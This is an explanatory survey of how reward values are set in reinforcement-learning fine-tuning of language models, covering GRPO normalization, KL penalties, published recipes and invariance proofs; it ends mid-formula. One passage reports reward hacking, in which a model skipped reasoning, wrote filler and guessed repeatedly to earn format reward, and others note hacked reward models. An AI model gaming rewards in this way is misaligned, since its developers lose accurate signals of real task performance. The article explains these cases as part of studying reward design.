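# Setting reward values in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

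## What reward values are and how they enter a training step

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and usually to follow instructions. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. When the grader is a program that checks answers, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against test cases, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models. *Tulu 3* uses the same training objective as earlier work on human preferences, but replaces the learned preference model with a checking function that returns a positive number α for a correct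 answer and 0 for anything else.

A verifier is a program that sorts answers into outcomes such as correct, wrong, or perhaps partly correct. The reward value is the number a training run assigns to each outcome. A mathematics problem doesn't determine this number, so somebody has to choose it. Many runs use 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses +1 and −1, while *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) represents the positive and negative rewards with symbols and doesn't specify their values. Whether the difference matters depends on how the algorithm uses the numbers.

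### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the model samples several complete answers, called rollouts. Sampling takes the large majority of a step's time, according to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs. The verifier then assigns an outcome to each rollout, and the reward function turns the outcome into a number. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run with 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded answers.

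Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(y)$ for the reward. The run tries to raise the average reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of that sum is itself an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

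This is the policy gradient, and a few rollouts are enough to estimate it roughly. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ points in the direction that makes rollout $y$ more likely. The reward multiplies this factor, so a larger positive reward contributes a larger update in that direction, and a negative reward contributes an update in the opposite direction.

Gradient estimates from a few rollouts are noisy, and the standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. If $b$ does not depend on the answer, this does not change the expected gradient, because the extra term is $b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. The difference $R(y) - b$ is called the advantage. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

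Older methods, chiefly PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), train a second network of similar size to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, uses the group's average reward as the baseline, and divides by the spread of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

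Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$. In its simplest form, the update is $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The full version also multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. This ratio is clipped, typically to within about 20% of 1, to limit how far a single batch can move the model.

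### A group of four rollouts

Suppose one prompt has four rollouts: one correct, one partly correct and two wrong. Correct answers receive a reward of 1, partly correct answers 0.5 and wrong answers 0. The mean reward is 0.375. The squared deviations average 0.172, so the standard deviation is about 0.415. (Dividing by three instead of four would give 0.479 and shrink every advantage by 13%.) The last column shows the normalized advantages for the same four answers under a binary reward, which gives the partly correct answer 0.

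| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Normalized advantage | Normalized advantage, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.625 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Partly correct | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

A reward of 0 makes both wrong answers less likely here, so it is not neutral. The partly correct answer gets half the reward of the correct one but only a fifth of its advantage. Under the binary reward, its advantage becomes negative, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely. The sign changes at a reward of one third, where the partly correct answer's reward equals the group's average.

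The third column can also be used without further normalization. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops the division by the standard deviation, along with a separate division by answer length, and calls the result Dr. GRPO. The paper argues that dividing by each group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. With eight rollouts and rewards of 1 and 0, one success gives a standard deviation of 0.331, so the division roughly triples the deviations, while four successes give 0.5, so it doubles them. The division also changes what training maximizes. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 raises the probability $t$ of a correct answer, averaged over questions, while GRPO raises something close to the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{t}$.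 Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the rewards' overall scale. Changing the rewards in the example to 10, 5, 0 and 0 would multiply the third column by ten and leave the fourth unchanged.

### The KL penalty

Many runs add a term that holds the model near its starting point. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities have moved apart. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, with $\rho$ the reference probability divided by the current one. The estimate is zero where the two models agree; a token that has become twice as likely costs about 0.19, times β. GRPO puts this penalty directly into the loss, outside the rewards, so it never enters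 the group average. β therefore sets an exchange rate between reward and drift, and in an algorithm that preserves the reward scale, doubling every reward has the same effect on the balance as halving β.

The penalty weight β varies widely. DeepSeekMath used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets β to zero. It argues that the penalty was there to protect a learned reward model, which is accurate only near its training data, and that a rule-based verifier does not have this weakness. *LANG* (2026), a method for multilingual reasoning, describes omitting the penalty as common practice. The argument holds for the accuracy of the reward, but abilities that the verifier never checks can still suffer. In PPO runs with a verifier, *Tulu 3* found that a lower β let the model drift further,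 and that more drift typically meant a lower average across all evaluations.

### Three choices inside "reward magnitude"

People speak loosely of making a reward bigger, and the phrase covers three separate decisions. With three outcomes there are three numbers to set, and any such set (with correct above wrong) has the form offset + scale × (1, u, 0) for correct, partly correct and wrong. The reward scale is the gap between the highest and the lowest value. The reward offset is a constant added to all of them. The partial-credit ratio u says where partial credit sits between wrong and correct:

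$$u = \frac{\text{partial} - \text{wrong}}{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}$$

| Correct / partly correct / wrong | Scale | Offset | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 / 5 / 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 / −0.5 / −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 / 0.5 / 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row has the same ratio as the first, although it appears to give no partial credit. The fifth row doubles the reward for correct answers and leaves the other rewards unchanged. This doubles the scale but also halves the ratio, so an experiment comparing it with the first row could not show which change mattered.

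Real schemes mix all three. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) gives 4.0 for a correct number, 1.5 for one within 10% of the truth, 0 for any other readable answer and −0.5 for an absent or unreadable one. The scale, from lowest to highest of these rewards, is 4.5. The ratio u depends on which answers count as "wrong". It is 0.375 measured from the reward for a readable wrong answer and 0.44 measured from the reward for an absent or unreadable one. The scheme also adds bonuses for formatting and for showing steps, so one correct answer can receive 7.5 and another 4.1. In a group where all the answers are correct, those with below-average bonuses would get negative advantages.

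### Difficulty as pass rate

The effect of a reward value also depends on how often the model succeeds. The usual measure is the pass rate $p$, the share of a model's sampled answers to a prompt that are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it as $p_x(\theta)$, since it depends on both the prompt $x$ and the model's parameters $\theta$. A problem's difficulty therefore changes as the model does. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, the average pass rate on the same set of 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

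With a binary reward, if the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate and $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, the probability is under 1% at a pass rate of 50% and about 66% at a pass rate of 5%. Verma describes the extreme case, a first run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. No positive reward for a correct answer would have changed that, because the model never produced one.

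Verma notes that as the model improves, prompts that used to give mixed groups start to give all-correct ones. Hard prompts can also start to give mixed groups when the model begins to solve them now and then, so whether the middle band of useful prompts shrinks depends on the task mix. Verma's claim that hard prompts stay all-wrong and the band shrinks is too strong as a general rule. With partial credit, a group with no correct answers can still have a spread of rewards if some of its answers are partly correct. Verma recommends graded rewards for this reason, but warns that they give a model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

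In practice p is only an estimate. If a prompt's true pass rate is 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight samples will contain no passing response, making the prompt look impossible. Samples also accumulate slowly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 prompts through five GRPO runs of 120 steps each. Each prompt came up only about 6.7 times per run, and the model changed between appearances.

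### The question, and the measure that answers it

"What is the best reward scale?" is incomplete as it stands. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has a formulation that carries over to language models. Let $r$ be a candidate reward function, $L$ the training algorithm and $F$ a fitness function that scores the finished agent. Adding the starting model $M$ and the task mix $D$ gives

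$$r^* = \arg\max_r\, F\big(L(M, D; r)\big)$$

The goal is to find the reward values that produce the best final model on the measure the designer cares about. Values that work for one combination of model, task mix and algorithm may fail for another.

The separation of $r$ from $F$ goes back at least to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), summarizing follow-up work by Singh and others, notes that the best training reward for an agent with limited capacities may differ from the fitness function. Language-model runs are limited too, with finite steps and a few rollouts per prompt, and there is direct evidence that the point applies to them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool,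 using three reward functions and three seeds (random starting numbers) for each. Over the training length common to all the runs, rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results at every seed, even when results were measured by exact match. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports cases in which rewarding partly correct outputs impeded training, as judged by a separate ground-truth reward.

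The training reward cannot serve as $F$ when the reward values vary. In the group of four, raising partial credit from 0 to 0.5 lifts the average reward from 0.25 to 0.375 without changing any answer. A fixed measure such as accuracy on held-out problems avoids this, but the choice of measure can determine which reward values come out best. Some of the smaller models in *Tulu 3* scored as high as 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but tended to do worse on other tests; the released model of that size scored 87.6% on GSM8K. DeepSeek-AI kept a reward for staying in one language although it slightly lowered performance, because readers prefer the result. Zhu and colleagues trained one model only on its correct answers and another only to avoid its wrong ones. The first was more accurate than the original model on a single attempt, but solved fewer problems than the original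 when given more than eight attempts at each. The second did better than the original at nearly every number of attempts, up to 256.

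## The values in published training recipes and the reasons given for them

Developers usually set reward values by hand, and they choose different numbers for similar tasks. *CodeRL* (2022) used an early and much-copied scheme to train a model to write programs. Each program was compiled and run on unit tests, which are small checks with known inputs and outputs. A program earned +1 if it passed every test, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, −0.6 if it crashed, and −1 if it did not compile. On a scale where a compile error is 0 and a full pass is 1, a crash scores 0.2 and a failed test 0.35, so a program that runs but gives wrong output gets partial credit even though its reward is negative.

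The effect of that −0.3 depended on a baseline. For each problem, the model also generated one program by greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step), and the algorithm subtracted that program's reward from the reward of the sampled program. A sampled program that failed a test therefore received +0.7 and became more likely if the greedy program did not compile, but received −1.3 if the greedy program passed. *CodeRL* presents the baseline as a way to let the model explore imperfect programs, but it gives no argument for the four reward values, which it defines "heuristically".

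*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same four values. When a problem has no tests, the reward is +1 if the code compiles and −1 if it doesn't. *StepCoder* (2024) also uses the penalties of −1, −0.6 and −0.3.

*Tulu 3* instead used a single constant, setting the reward α for a correct answer to 10 after pilot experiments and not tuning it further. The balance between the reward and the KL penalty depends on the size of α relative to the penalty coefficient β, so choosing α in the pilot experiments in effect meant choosing that ratio.

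### Recipes since DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* adds an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. The format reward is for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The paper's description of the reward design doesn't include the value of either reward, so people who wanted to reproduce the result had to choose their own. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts, describes 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one as typical, with the same choices for format.

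*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *DAPO* keeps GRPO's normalization, so these values alone would have the same effect as 1 and 0. But it also applies a length penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer at the length limit therefore gets 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, both answers would get 0.

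In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They took the two-part reward from DeepSeek-R1 but set their own values: +1 for correct format or −1 for incorrect format, plus +2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one or −2 for a missing or unreadable one. A correct answer in the right format totals 3, a wrong one in the right format −0.5, and an unreadable one in the wrong format −3. There is no partial credit, so an answer that misidentifies one of seven inhabitants still gets −1.5.

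Three other recipes combine correctness and format in similar ways. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions about gene editing, with +2 for the right choice and +1 for the right format. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used +1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required box and −1 for a wrong answer without it. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) used +1 for a correct boxed answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for no box.

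Some of the apparent difference in harshness between these recipes is only notation. If each recipe's rewards are rescaled so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.42 in Xie and colleagues' recipe, 0.25 in Wang and colleagues', and one third in the other two. Subtracting 2 from Yin and colleagues' totals of 3, 1 and 0 gives the 1, −1 and −2 of *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, so those two schemes differ only in the reward offset, except that Yin and colleagues reward correct but badly formatted answers separately.

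Two recipes from 2026 use finer grading. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) starts from hand-set base rewards for grade-school mathematics, with six levels for the answer and separate rewards for tags. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trains a web-search agent. A language model grades each answer on a five-step rubric, and successful answers earn a small bonus for tool calls.

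Binary rewards of 1 and 0 remain common. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) uses them without a format reward, while *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gives 0 to badly formatted answers as well as wrong ones. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) takes its reward from *Logic-RL*. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) trains a router for an agent's memory and penalizes a wrong result more heavily than a malformed one. *CoRPO* (2025), which uses a four-point rating, and *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), which trains a model to recognize emotions in video clips, both report choosing among alternative rewards.

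| Recipe | Year | Value per outcome | Reason given with the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeRL* | 2022 | All tests passed +1, test failed −0.3, crash −0.6, compile error −1 | None ("heuristically") |
| *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 2023 | Same four values | Guidance toward better code; none for the sizes |
| *Tulu 3* | 2024 | Correct 10, otherwise 0 | Pilot experiments |
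| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | Accuracy plus format at equal weight, no numbers | Rules resist hacking; none for the weights |
| Xie and colleagues | 2025 | Format +1 or −1; answer correct +2, wrong −1.5, missing or unreadable −2 | Rules revised against hacking; none for the sizes |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | Correct +1, wrong −1, minus up to 1 for length | Accuracy resists hacking; none for the sizes |
| *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* | 2025 | Same design as Xie and colleagues | Taken from *Logic-RL* |
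| Yin and colleagues | 2025 | Correct +2, format +1, otherwise 0 | Purpose of each part; none for the sizes |
| *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* | 2025 | Correct 1, otherwise 0 | Simplicity |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Correct +1, wrong but boxed −0.5, wrong and badly formatted −1 | None |
| *CoRPO* | 2025 | Ratings of −2, −1, 1 and 2 | Comparison with a 0–10 scale |
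| *From Lossy to Verified* | 2026 | Correct +1, format error −1, wrong −1.5, small usage costs | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Weights: accuracy 4, evidence 2, grounding 2, citation 1, format 0.5, reasoning structure 0.5 | Coarse grid search |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | 2026 | Correct 1, wrong −1, no boxed answer −2, minus a length penalty | None |
| *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* | 2026 | Correct 1, wrong or badly formatted 0 | Simplicity and common practice |
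| Ahmadi and colleagues | 2026 | Exact +3, exact after trimming spaces +1.5, within 10% +0.9, within 20% +0.5, wrong −1.5, missing −2.5; format from −4 to +5 | None |
| Nong and colleagues | 2026 | 0.9 × (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), tool bonus of up to 15%, penalties for format and repetition | Room for the bonus; coarse levels suit the grader |

### Simplicity and reward hacking

Simplicity is a good reason to use only two reward values. There is no partial-credit ratio to choose, and GRPO's normalization cancels the size of the gap between the two values, so neither needs tuning. Format can still affect the reward through the verifier, which in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* counts a right answer in the wrong tags as a failure. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* offers a stronger reason to leave format out, citing a finding that models trained on accuracy alone, with well-designed prompts,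 still learned the desired format quickly.

The reason developers state most forcefully is the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. *DeepSeek-R1* avoids learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers saw them being hacked in large runs, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline. *DAPO* makes a similar case. This argument supports checking answers by rule, but it has no bearing on the number the rule returns, since a checker that returns 5 for a correct answer is as hard to fool as one that returns 1.

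Xie and colleagues give the most concrete account of reward hacking. Under their early rules, the model skipped the reasoning, put it inside the answer tags, guessed repeatedly, or wrote filler such as "thinking process here". They then tightened the definition of correct format, for instance by requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in order. The repairs they describe changed which outputs earned +1 and which earned −1.

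Reward hacking affects the size of a reward when a scheme rewards something other than the answer. Nong and colleagues worried that a bonus for tool use would encourage pointless searches, so they multiply it by the accuracy reward. An agent that answers incorrectly gets no bonus, however many searches it makes.

### Keeping correctness above format

When a recipe adds several rewards together, their sizes determine which kind of answer scores highest. Nong and colleagues say their design puts correctness first, and the tool bonus is small enough to preserve that order. A mostly correct answer with the full bonus earns about 0.78, less than the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no bonus, and the same ordering holds at every step of the rubric. Penalties can reverse this order. Each detected repetition subtracts 0.05, so before any bonus, a fully correct answer with six repetitions gets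 0.6, while a mostly correct answer with no penalties gets 0.675.

The base rewards of Ahmadi and colleagues can score a well-formatted wrong answer above a correct answer with missing tags. A response with all four tags in place earns 5 points for format, so with a wrong answer it totals 3.5. A response that gives the exact answer but omits the two tags around its reasoning totals 2. It earns 3 points for the answer, misses the 3 points for an exact format match, and gets +0.5 for each tag present and −1 for each one missing. If both responses are in the same group, the wrong one gets the higher advantage. The problem fades once the model formats everything properly, because subtracting the group average cancels a format reward that every rollout receives.

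*From Lossy to Verified* penalizes a wrong result (−1.5) more than a format error (−1), the reverse of most recipes. If a response can receive only one of these penalties, and ignoring the small usage costs, the expected reward for a properly formatted attempt is $q - 1.5(1-q)$, where $q$ is the model's probability of being right. This is worse than −1 whenever $q$ is below 0.2, so the model would do better on those questions by producing malformed output. This side effect is easy to miss in a list of coefficients, though it may never occur in practice.

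### Rare success

Graded rewards also help when every answer in a group fails. *CodeRL* reports that all the programs sampled for a problem very often fail even the example tests. Its four reward levels still score a program that runs above one that does not compile.

What the model learns from such groups depends on what the levels measure. If two of eight rollouts give wrong answers in boxes and the other six have no box, the mean reward under *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* is −1.75. The two wrong answers then have advantages of +0.75 before normalization and become more likely. This teaches the model to use the box, which is useful early on because the verifier can only score an answer as correct if it can locate it, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics. Nong and colleagues' rubric is closer to the task itself, and they keep it to five levels so that training doesn't depend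 on the grading model's fine numerical calibration.

### Copying and the cost of a sweep

Researchers have a good reason to copy an earlier paper's reward when they are testing something else. Wang and colleagues compared ways of weighting long and short answers, and they gave every method the same reward so that it could not account for differences in the results. Their experiment therefore did not test the reward itself.

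A copied reward value may also have a different effect in a new recipe. *CodeRL* gives −0.3 for a failed test and measures it against a greedy baseline. If the same reward were measured against a group average, the sign of the resulting advantage would depend on how the other rollouts did. Papers can also lose details of the practice they copy. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* cites *DeepSeek-R1* in describing its binary reward as common practice, although *DeepSeek-R1* adds a separate format reward.

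The compute needed for a sweep (a series of runs that differ only in the values under test) is a likely reason for setting values by hand, though none of the seventeen recipes states it. *Tulu 3* comes closest, reporting that tuning stopped after the pilot experiments. In a search built on top of their base rewards, Ahmadi and colleagues screened 50 candidate reward functions in about 40 hours on one consumer GPU, or about 48 minutes per candidate. Their model had 3 billion parameters, and each run trained only small added matrices for 500 steps. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had about twenty times as many steps on a far larger model, and repeating each setting with several seeds would multiply the compute further.

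### Recipes with a trial behind them

The clearest case of a search over reward weights comes from Liu and colleagues, who used "a coarse grid search on a validation subset", aiming to balance logical rigor and accuracy. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model proposes competing explanations for what a person in a clip is feeling, compares them with the evidence and names the emotions. Six reward components, each between 0 and 1, cover the accuracy of the labels, the output format, the structure of the reasoning, references to the competing explanations, consistency with the listed evidence, and agreement with human-verified cues. The weights sum to 10, with 4 for accuracy.

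The paper doesn't list the grid, the scores of the losing settings, or how rigor was weighed against accuracy. The grid must have been coarse. A factor common to all the rewards cancels out under GRPO, which leaves five free ratios. Trying three values for each would take 243 runs, which seems unlikely if each ran for 4,500 steps like the final run.

The ablations removed one reward component at a time. With the full reward, the model reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 43.0 on fine-grained emotions. The score fell to 38.4 without the accuracy reward, 39.3 without the reward for agreement with human-verified cues, and 40.3 without the citation reward. Each component therefore helped in this experiment, and the losses follow the same order as the weights (4, 2 and 1), which is mildly reassuring. But the ablations didn't test other nonzero weights, so a weight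 of 3 or 6 for accuracy might have done as well as 4 or better.

*CoRPO* is the only one of the seventeen to report results for a set of values it rejected. It compares ratings of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with whole-number ratings from 0 to 10. The four-point version raised the average score over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56 on tasks like those in training, while the score for success in at least one of 16 attempts fell from 0.85 to 0.83. *CoRPO* attributes the gain to the coarser grading, which avoids small differences in partial credit. But the spacing changed too. The four-point scale has a double step between −1 and 1, while the steps from 0 to 10 are equal, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from having fewer levels.

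### What the pattern of recipes can establish

Five of the seventeen recipes state their reward values without giving a reason: *CodeRL*, Wang and colleagues, *From Lossy to Verified*, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, and Ahmadi and colleagues. Another five justify the kind of reward or its components but not their sizes. Only three report testing their values against alternatives. *DAPO* is typical in testing other parts of its reward but not the central values. Adding its length penalty to two earlier changes coincided with a rise from 38% to 41% on AIME 2024, but it reports no run that varies the +1 and −1. The seventeen recipes are not a random sample, so these counts indicate a common practice but not its exact frequency. Controlled comparisons exist elsewhere, including ablations by the ToolRL and Magistral projects.

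Published recipes usually start with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. They typically add a smaller bonus or penalty for format, and developers add intermediate reward levels when full success is rare. The recipes show that these choices are common, but they are much weaker evidence that the choices are good. A strong result with +1 and −1 shows that those values were adequate in that system, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure all confound the effect of a reward.

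Unreported failures weaken the inference further. *Tulu 3* does not report the pilot runs behind its choice of 10, and Liu and colleagues do not report the losing points on their grid, though these results would show whether nearby values do worse. Runs that collapsed because of badly chosen values are seldom published. The literature would look much as it does now whether 1 and 0 were the best possible values or merely good enough that few people had a reason to try others.

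## Mathematical results on which changes to reward values alter training

Some differences between published reward values cannot affect training, and a few lines of algebra can identify them. Which differences matter depends mostly on whether the algorithm divides each group's advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does but Dr. GRPO does not.

### Scale and offset under normalization

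Take a group of rollouts with rewards $r_i$, mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Replace every reward by $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. The mean becomes $am + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a m + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the offset $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $a$. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the same short proof, and *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms the result on frozen groups of responses, where shifting or rescaling the rewards left the training coefficients unchanged. Rewards enter the GRPO loss only through the advantages, so these changes leave the whole training run the same, whatever the group size, optimizer or KL penalty.

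Any binary reward that puts correct above wrong has the form offset + scale × (1, 0). If a share $\hat p$ of the group is correct, every such reward gives correct answers an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and wrong answers $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$, so the choice of the two values doesn't affect the advantages. If runs with rewards of 1 and 0 differ from runs with 0 and −1 under this algorithm, the difference comes from another part of the pipeline or from chance. With three outcomes, the partial-credit ratio u is the only property of the reward values that affects the advantages.

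Implementations add a small constant, often $10^{-6}$, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying the rewards by $a$ then has the same effect as dividing that constant by $a$, which would matter only if the rewards were around a millionth in scale.

The more important limit is that the proof covers only multiplying the total reward by a factor. A recipe that adds accuracy and format rewards can rescale one without the other, and *MO-GRPO* derives when this reverses the order of two answers. The paper's method normalizes the reward components separately before adding them, which also cancels each component's scale.

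### Groups with only two outcomes

The same proof reveals a problem with partial credit. A partly correct answer can receive the same advantage as a fully correct one, because when a group contains only two distinct rewards, the advantages don't depend on the size of the gap between them. Suppose a group contains one partly correct answer and three wrong ones. If partial credit is 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433. The advantages are 1.73 for the partly correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Raising partial credit to 1 leaves these advantages unchanged.

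The table gives the advantage of a partly correct answer for three values of u, with correct at 1 and wrong at 0.

| Group of four | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partly correct, three wrong | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| One correct, one partly correct, two wrong | −0.42 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| One correct, three partly correct | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

So u has an effect only in groups that contain all three outcomes. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no normalized advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for a group of four and 2.65 for a group of eight. A single partly correct answer among wrong ones gets this maximum advantage, just as a single correct answer would. A developer who sets partial credit to 0.1 to keep its effect small therefore still gets the full effect whenever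 no rollout is correct.

This is the usual case on hard prompts. Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time and partly correctly 20% of the time, and responses are sampled in groups of eight. About 77% of groups will contain only partly correct and wrong answers, and about 15% will be all wrong. The value of u affects only the groups that contain all three outcomes, which are about 6% of the total.

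Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also received a small reward for predicting what they would observe next, weighted by a coefficient λ. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward accounted for most of the remaining differences in reward, and normalization scaled those differences up to full size. Runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, ending at a success rate of 0% or 1%. Their largest advantages were between 7 and 9, with no trend across the values of λ. These advantages exceed 1.73 because the software pooled up to 200 individual steps into one group. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of runs without the prediction reward.

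A penalty for invalid actions also entered the same pool, so the sweep over λ alone can't show which term caused the collapse. But the baseline runs had that penalty too, and none of them collapsed. The cancellation holds only while the prediction reward dominates the spread within the group, so a small enough λ would end it.

Noisy graded rewards cause a milder version of the problem, because normalization enlarges small differences even when they are only noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from a learned reward model. Dropping the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The division made little difference on mathematics with binary rewards.

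### Reward scale without the division

In Dr. GRPO, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages. Such a constant matters only in algorithms with no baseline, where rewards of 1 and 0 produce updates only from correct answers and rewards of 0 and −1 produce updates only from wrong answers, although the expected gradient is the same. Multiplying every reward by 10 in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by 10, and how this affects training depends on the optimizer.

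Under plain gradient descent, the parameters move by the learning rate times the gradient, so multiplying every reward by ten has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. A run can diverge at one reward scale and learn very slowly at another, but retuning the learning rate removes the difference.

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. In simplified notation, each parameter moves by

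$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

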